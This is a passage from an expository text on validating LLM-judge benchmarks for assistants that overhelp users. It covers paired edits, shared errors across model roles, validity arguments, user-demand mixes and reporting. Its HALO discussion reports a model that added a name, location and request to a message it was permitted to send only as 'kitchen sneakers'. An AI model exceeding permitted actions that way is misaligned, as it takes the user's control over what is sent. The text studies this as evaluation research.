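Chen and colleagues did not run several of their planned tests. Their abstract reports that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but they state in the body of the paper that they did not measure this. They also did not test whether combining votes raises R, or how much a judge's accuracy is inflated when it is scored against labels inherited from a generator instead of labels from blinded readers. They describe the study as covering four domains but give no separate results for them.

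### Paired edits for demand

An author could build the same kind of test for the coding assistant by taking a message and a reply, keeping the reply fixed, and making two edited copies of the message. Here the reply is the finished file (s = 4).

| Version | Message sent with the error log | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "My script crashes with this error. Can you show me where to look?" | Overhelps |
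| Style edit | "hi, script crashes w/ this error, can u show me where to look?" | Overhelps |
| Demand edit | "My script crashes with this error. Can you fix it for me?" | Does not overhelp |

The label is the same whether "Fix it for me" means the corrected lines (d = 3) or the finished file (d = 4), because the mismatch is 1 or 0. The author has to check this for every pair. If the edit only raised demand from a hint to an explanation, the mismatch would fall from 3 to 2 and the finished file would still count as overhelping, so a judge would be right to keep its verdict.

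She should also include demand edits with a brief reply. An explanation (s = 2) doesn't overhelp either user, so the verdict should stay the same. A judge that changes its verdict is reacting to the wording of the request rather than the mismatch.

It is hard to edit style without changing meaning. In the overclaiming study, the model that padded sentences used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Annotators found that 67% of the padded sentences in the first batch had changed in meaning. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve this, but a program that searched for such phrases brought the share down to 11%. Similarly, adding "I've been stuck on this for three hours" to a request suggests that the user now wants the whole fix. Length was the clue in the scripted benchmark, so the author needs a way to vary it without changing what the user seems to want. She might paste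 in more of the error log.

People should confirm every edit without knowing its purpose. They could see the two messages in random order and say which user wants more help, whether both want the same, or whether they can't tell. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a study of edited cases and rules in which three reviewers independently examined 400 of the 6,913 edited pairs. They learned what each edit was meant to do only after judging its effect, and they also checked that it had left everything else in the case alone. For demand, reviewers would check that the error and the deadline had stayed the same.

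The pattern of verdicts then shows what the judge responds to.

| After the style edit | After the demand edit | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Changes in the right direction | The judge reads the request and applies the rule |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The judge ignores the request, and may be labelling the reply alone |
| Changes | Changes | The judge may be reacting to any edit, so the second change proves little |
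| Changes | Stays the same | The judge follows style and misses demand |
| Stays the same | Changes in the wrong direction | The judge notices the request but applies the rule backwards |

One pair could produce any of these patterns by chance, so the author needs many pairs. With 100 independent demand edits, an R of 0.32 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. She should also report how often the judge labelled both versions correctly, because R also counts changes in the wrong direction.

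The reviewers here are outsiders, which is acceptable because the test concerns what the message expresses. For the same reason, passing the test doesn't show that a judge can tell what a user wanted when the message contains only an error log.

### One model family in several roles

One language model can cheaply write the users' messages, label the exchanges and judge the results. Suppose the model treats any mention of a deadline as a sign that the user wants the finished file. It writes no deadlines into the messages of simulated users who want a hint, labels replies to real users by the same rule, and applies that rule again as the judge. The judge's scores then look excellent, even though users who have a deadline but want a hint are missing from the simulated data and mislabeled in the real data.

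As with the mistaken annotators earlier, agreement can't reveal such an error. A labeller and a judge that are each right about 80% of items will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are independent, but on all of them if they make exactly the same mistakes.

Using a model to decide which items to keep can also introduce shared errors. In an early version of the overclaiming study, an edit could enter the test only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. That model rejected all 12 of the strength edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, its output identified the change but described it as unimportant. If the rule had stayed in place, the only strength edits in the test would have been ones that a model could already recognize as widening the claim, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were.

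Chen and colleagues responded by using separate model families to write, check and judge the edits. This is sensible but not sufficient, because models from different companies can share a weakness. When asked whether the edited sentence claimed more, the checking model detected 24.1% of scope edits and only 8.8% of strength edits. The seven judges had the same weakness even though they came from other families. Similarly, models agreed with one another about social media users' emotions but not with the users. The study was protected because people decided which edits counted.

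A plausible answer can also pass a validation test whatever the labels are. In their work on articulation, Spangher and colleagues showed a model some labelled examples and asked it to pick the criterion behind the labels from four options. Llama-3.1-8B picked the intended criterion 47% of the time. They then replaced the labels with ones based on an unrelated feature, such as length or whether the text contained a question mark. The model still picked the original criterion 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had barely used the labels. An author can run the same control by replacing her labels with irrelevant ones and checking that her validation test now fails.

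### When agreement is good evidence

Chen and colleagues' definition of validation power implies that high agreement is good evidence of validity whenever simple predictors do much worse than people. Their conclusion that high agreement is evidence of invariance and not of validity therefore goes too far. They reason that a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly invariant, but such a judge would match only half of the labels on the 1,000 scripted users.

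Agreement can even establish sensitivity if the labelled items include the right pairs. When a demand edit reverses the correct label, a judge that gives both versions the same verdict is right about exactly one of them. A judge that changes its verdict is right about both or neither. So

accuracy on these pairs ≤ R + (1 − R) / 2 = (1 + R) / 2.

On pairs of messages that differ only in demand, a judge with the average R of 0.319 could be right about no more than 66% of the messages. Conversely, a judge that is right about 90% of them must have an R of at least 0.8. This doesn't contradict the proof that S and R are independent, because accuracy on the pairs is a separate measurement. The usual problem is that ordinary label sets contain few such pairs.

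Agreement with an ordinary set of labels is useful evidence about a judge of demand under three conditions. First, the labels must be independent of the judge and of whatever generated the text. Ideally, users stated what they wanted before they saw the reply. Second, the evidence given to the judge must reveal the demand, or a high score will have come from a clue or from knowing what most users want. Third, surface predictors must do badly in the same input mode. If people match 90% of such labels, the best surface predictor matches 55% and the judge matches 88%, dismissing the judge's score would be unreasonable.

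If real users who want hints do write shorter messages, a judge that relies on length will estimate the rate of overhelping quite well for those users. That is a fair reason to use the judge on the same kind of messages, although counting words would be cheaper. The shortcut would fail if message length changed for an unrelated reason. For example, if a new version of the code editor attached 200 words of error log to every message, a rule that only flags replies to messages under 30 words would never flag a reply again.

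## What claims such a benchmark can support

Suppose a researcher has taken all the precautions described so far. Her judge interprets requests correctly, and she has found no unintended clues to the labels. She runs an assistant on 1,000 scripted exchanges, the judge flags 240 replies, and she writes, "The system overhelps 24% of users." Even if every label is right, the result doesn't establish a rate for real users, because none took part.

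### Kane's validity argument

In Michael Kane's approach, the argument from a score to a claim has several steps, any of which can fail. The first, scoring, goes from a reply to its label. The second, generalisation, goes from the labels on these items to the rate the benchmark's author would expect on all items of the same kind. The third, extrapolation, goes from that rate to behaviour outside the test. The last, use, goes from there to a decision, such as whether a school should adopt the assistant.

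Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning and write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. The scores alone imply very little about the world, so most of the work lies in A. An author first says exactly what she wants to conclude and lists the assumptions it requires. She then gathers evidence for and against each assumption and narrows the conclusion where the evidence is weak.

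Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation. The test items must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Scripted benchmarks often fail the second condition. With 1,000 independent exchanges, the 24% would have a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. If a language model instead wrote 20 exchanges for each of 50 situations, and labels from the same situation correlated at 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large and the margin would grow to 5.8 points.

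Even a perfect generalisation reaches only the exchanges that the same generator would produce with the same mix of demands. Real users require extrapolation.

The evidence an author needs also depends on how the benchmark is used. A developer who wants to know whether this week's version overhelps more than last week's may need only the scripted exchanges. A school has to know what happens with its own students and decide how bad overhelping is compared with leaving a student stuck.

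### One headline at four strengths

The 240 flagged replies could have come about in many ways. Suppose that 400 of the scripted users say how much help they want, with 200 asking for a hint and 200 for the finished file. The other 600 paste only the error message, but 220 of them are scripted to want a hint and 380 to want the file. The system returns the finished file to all 600, so it overhelps 220 of them. It also overhelps 20 of the 200 users who asked for a hint, and gives the rest of the 400 the help they requested.

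| Claim | What the author would write |
|---|---|
| The system matched, or failed to match, the assigned demand | "In 24% of 1,000 scripted exchanges, the reply gave at least two levels more help than the script specified." |
| It inferred the demand from the evidence | "The system overhelped 10% of the scripted users who asked for a hint." |
| It serves real users' demands | "The system overhelps 24% of the people who use it in this code editor." |
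| It has a general ability to understand users | "The system is poor at understanding what users want." |

Scripted data alone supports only the first version. The author knows each assigned demand, so she mainly has to show that the judge identifies the help level correctly. She could have people rate a sample of replies without knowing d. The claim would fail if they found that many replies the judge had labeled as finished files were explanations that quoted the user's code. The claim does not concern the messages, so it would hold even if they had drifted from the script, but it is also of little interest to anyone choosing an assistant.

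The second version drops the 24% figure. Of the 240 flagged replies, 220 answered messages that gave no sign of the demand, so they don't show that the system misread anything. On the 400 explicit requests, the system mostly gave the help the user asked for. The author needs two further results to conclude that the system inferred the demand. People who see only the message should be able to recover d, and the system's help level should change in response to demand edits but not style edits. If the system writes short replies to short messages and hint requests happen to be short, style edits would change its help level and the claim would fail. Scripted exchanges with these checks can support the second claim, but only for messages like the scripted ones.

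Low scores also don't establish that nobody can infer demand. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict young people's life outcomes. All the models did badly, which led some researchers to ask whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that they are, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as a small sample or important unrecorded facts.

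For the third version, the author needs exchanges from the code editor itself and the users' own statements of what they wanted, preferably made before they saw the reply. She could ask 500 randomly chosen users what they wanted. If only 6% of them received at least two levels too much, the claim of 24% would be wrong, but the first two versions would be unaffected. A faithful user simulator would make the extrapolation more plausible, but she would need data from real users to know that it was faithful.

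The fourth version extends beyond this editor and beyond help levels. It predicts that the system will also misjudge when to interrupt, whom a spoken request addresses, and what a customer means by a vague complaint. Good performance on those tasks would be evidence against this version. So would finding that one added instruction, such as "start with a hint unless the user asks for more", removed most of the overhelping, because the problem would then be a bad default rather than a lack of understanding.

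### Whose verdicts are they?

Some researchers have collected human judgments to support claims that go beyond their benchmarks' labels. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi et al., 2026) tests whether assistants act on needs that a user implies but doesn't state. One model plans each dialogue and writes the scoring rubric before the assistant replies. A second model writes the user's messages, and a judge marks the reply as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

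In the hardest kind of item, called recovery, the user has finished the task and is signing off. In one example, the user says he will load his hatchback with equipment for an installation after work. A reply passes if it adds something useful based on an earlier detail, such as advice to pack the car in reverse order of installation, and fails if it only wishes him good luck. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2% of these items.

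Harfi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4, with people on 45 items that had at least three human ratings each. The judge matched the majority verdict exactly on 29 items (64%) and was one step away on another 13. On the remaining three, people passed a reply that the judge failed. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.79. Because the raters could see the rubric, the comparison shows that the judge applies the rubric roughly as people do, but not that the rubric describes what a user would want.

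Harfi and colleagues excluded a rater for agreeing too little with the judge, under a rule they had set in advance. The exclusion favours the judge, and it is an odd way to select people whose task is to check it. The effect was small. If they had kept the rater, weighted kappa over individual ratings would have been 0.48 instead of 0.50.

In their second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies to the recovery items with and without the rubric as an instruction, and eight raters compared the two versions. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the rubric-guided reply in 80% of 144 comparisons (95% interval 74% to 86%). Even when the original reply had already passed, they preferred the rubric-guided one in 70% of comparisons.

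Harfi and colleagues conclude that their benchmark scores "something users want to receive". The study doesn't show this, because the raters were online workers reading synthetic dialogues, with no real users whose wishes could be checked. The raters also had to say which reply was "more helpful and proactive". Someone who found the extra advice more proactive but slightly annoying could mention this in a one-sentence explanation, but the 80% counts only the choices. The result is fairly good evidence that outside readers like such advice in these dialogues, for one model and one kind of item, but real users who have just signed off may not want it.

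*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on a larger scale and allowed for cases where it was best not to help. Ten models acted as assistants in 400 constructed scenarios with simulated email, calendars, chats and payments. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. When they rejected a response, they recorded whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too much or too little.

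The annotators, who were judging on behalf of invented people, rejected 3,575 responses, of which 2,188 (61.2%) were premature or excessive. Those 2,188 are 27% of all responses, a figure close to the 24% in the example, and it would be just as easy to misquote. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of needs doesn't show how often such failures occur in everyday use, and that the verdicts don't represent a universal user preference.

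Each response also received only one verdict, so it is unclear how often a second annotator would have agreed. Two reviewers checked the 400 scenarios beforehand and disagreed about whether to approve 165 of them. They were judging the scenarios rather than the responses, but this suggests that disagreement about the responses could also be considerable. Pei and colleagues kept the same annotator for all the models in a scenario, which makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't make the overall rate more accurate.

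Some verdicts don't require guessing what anyone wants. In one scenario, the assistant has permission to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request, which the annotator called excessive. Both models had read the restriction, so the case is good evidence about whether they acted on the information they had. A verdict that a reminder came too early is weaker evidence, because some people like early reminders.

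### The mix of demands

Even with perfect labels from real users, a rate measured in one place may be wrong for another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the same system can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another, because they ask for different things. Software engineers call the distribution of demands in actual use the operational profile. If P(k) is the share of users in group k and r(k) is the rate of overhelping in that group, then

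overall rate = Σ P(k) × r(k).

The table applies this to the system that overhelped 24% of the scripted users. The two deployments are invented.

| Group | Rate of overhelping | Share in the benchmark | Share in a programming course | Share in a workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a hint | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Wants a hint but pastes only the error | 100% | 22% | 30% | 5% |
| Wants the finished file | 0% | 58% | 30% | 85% |
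| Overall rate | | 24% | 34% | 6% |

The system behaves identically in all three columns, and the differences between 6%, 24% and 34% come entirely from the users.

Zhao gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions resemble the first test 80% of the time and the second 20% would get correct answers about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be about 62%, so no single reading-comprehension score would predict accuracy for both people.

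Benchmark designers often have good reasons to use an unrealistic mix of cases. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail. A test of the first kind should contain many difficult and unusual cases, but the number of faults it finds is a poor measure of reliability. In a classic study of IBM software, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

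An author can often turn a fault-finding benchmark into an estimate by reweighting its groups, as in the table. However, reweighting cannot account for a group missing from the benchmark, such as users who send a screenshot. The members of each group must also resemble those in real use. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A system that responds well to the scripted "Can you show me where to look?" may therefore do worse with "no spoilers pls".

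A hidden demand adds another difficulty because the mix of demands among users is partly hidden too. The author can learn from server logs that 60% of users paste only an error message, but not how many of those users want a hint. She has to ask a sample of them. If she uses a language model to estimate the shares instead, its mistakes about individual users can bias the estimates for the whole population.

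A decision also has to allow for uncertainty. In an invented example, Zhao requires 95% confidence that a customer-support system fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't justify accepting the system. The same rule would suit a school that can tolerate only a certain amount of overhelping. Nobody has yet tested Zhao's full proposed framework, but the argument about the mix of demands is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the rest.

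### Does the score measure an ability?

The fourth claim is that the system has a general ability, and researchers disagree about how to establish this. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben, who also co-wrote the paper on Kane's approach, prefers the older account by Cronbach and Meehl. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and observable things. Researchers validate a test by checking those predictions, such as the predicted link between anxiety and sweating palms.

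Freiesleben mainly objects that the argument-based approach gives little help in working out what an ability such as reasoning is. An author can list the assumptions behind the claim "this system understands users" only if she already has some idea of what understanding users involves. He therefore recommends designing the network before the benchmark.

If a benchmark is meant to measure how well systems understand users, the network might predict that systems which adjust their help to explicit requests are also good at telling whom a remark addresses. It might also predict that they lose this advantage when the relevant evidence is missing, and that their scores are only weakly related to the length of their replies. Each prediction could turn out false, so the fourth claim can be tested and does more than describe a score favorably.

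ProactBench provides a partial test of this kind. Across 16 models, scores on recovery items had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, compared with 0.80 and 0.86 for the two other kinds of item. Harfi and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery items measure something new. That may be right, but the low correlation could also have less interesting causes. Fourteen of the models passed fewer than 20% of these items, and correlations tend to be lower when most scores fall in a narrow range. Different judge models also agreed poorly on recovery items, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.37. The claim would be more convincing if recovery scores also correlated highly with something the ability should predict, such as how often real users accept the assistant's suggestions.

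Latent-factor models are a statistical way to infer a few unobserved variables that could explain why scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main factor is often a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences abilities, and both abilities and measurement error influence scores. This model fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than an ordinary factor model did. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a method that extends scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to its size.

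This is a useful correction, but it doesn't protect against errors in hidden values. Suppose one language model wrote the users and assigned their demands in ten benchmarks. Systems that share that model's assumptions about users would do well on all ten, and a factor analysis would find a strong common factor. That factor might measure agreement with those assumptions.

Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity requires that the attribute being tested exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. The requirement is much easier to meet for user demand. User A wanted a hint, and her wish could affect what she writes or how she answers a question. If she pastes only the error message, her wish has not affected the text,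 so no label that an outsider derives from the text can validly measure that wish.

The accounts can complement one another, as Freiesleben accepts. An explicit argument with evidence for each link is enough to support the first three claims. The fourth also needs a network to define the ability, and a factor model can test part of that network if the benchmarks come from independent sources.

### What to report

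In many benchmark papers, readers can't tell which claim the evidence supports. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

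The review also found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. This figure is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

When labels depend on a hidden quantity, readers need six more pieces of information. The example entries describe the scripted benchmark in this section, and the check results are invented.

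| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the hidden value | The author assigned each demand, and a language model wrote the message from it |
| Who saw it | The model that wrote the messages and the program that computed the mismatch, but not the assistant or the judge |
| Recoverability | Readers of the message alone recovered the demand in 390 of 400 explicit requests, and did no better than guessing on the 600 bare error messages |
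| Surface baselines | Message length predicted the demand in 53% of explicit requests, where guessing gives 50% |
| Results under other plausible values | 14% to 38% overhelping, if between 20% and 60% of users who paste only the error want a hint |
| Population covered | Scripted English-speaking users of one code editor, and no real users |

The third and fourth entries concern the accuracy ceiling and validation power. Authors should report them separately for explicit and bare messages, because an average over both would hide that the demand is visible only in the explicit ones.

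The range in the fifth entry comes from recomputing the labels. The system gives the finished file to all 600 users who paste only the error. If 20% of them want a hint, it overhelps those 120 plus the 20 who asked for a hint, or 14% of all users. If 60% want a hint, it overhelps 360 plus 20, or 38%. Publishing only the 24% would imply that the author knew what share of the 600 wanted a hint, when she had assumed it.

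A comparison between systems may hold even when the rates are this uncertain. Suppose a second system answers every bare error message with an explanation and otherwise behaves the same. An explanation never overhelps, so its rate is 2% whatever those users want. The author can safely report that the second system overhelps less in these exchanges, although she can't say by how much. (It also leaves more users without the file they wanted, which she should report as well.)

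Other comparisons are less stable. When Harfi and colleagues replaced their judge on a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5's lead on recovery items fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 with one new judge and 5.0 with another. It remained first on those items, but a different model came first overall under both new judges. The three sets of results, all published, are better evidence that GPT-5.5 leads on recovery items than of how large its lead is.

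The population entry should distinguish the people who supplied the labels from the people the claim is about. Zhao also recommends recording the versions of the system and the judge, and the changes that would require a new assessment. For example, if the code editor starts asking users how much help they want before they send a message, the 600 bare error messages will no longer resemble what real users send.
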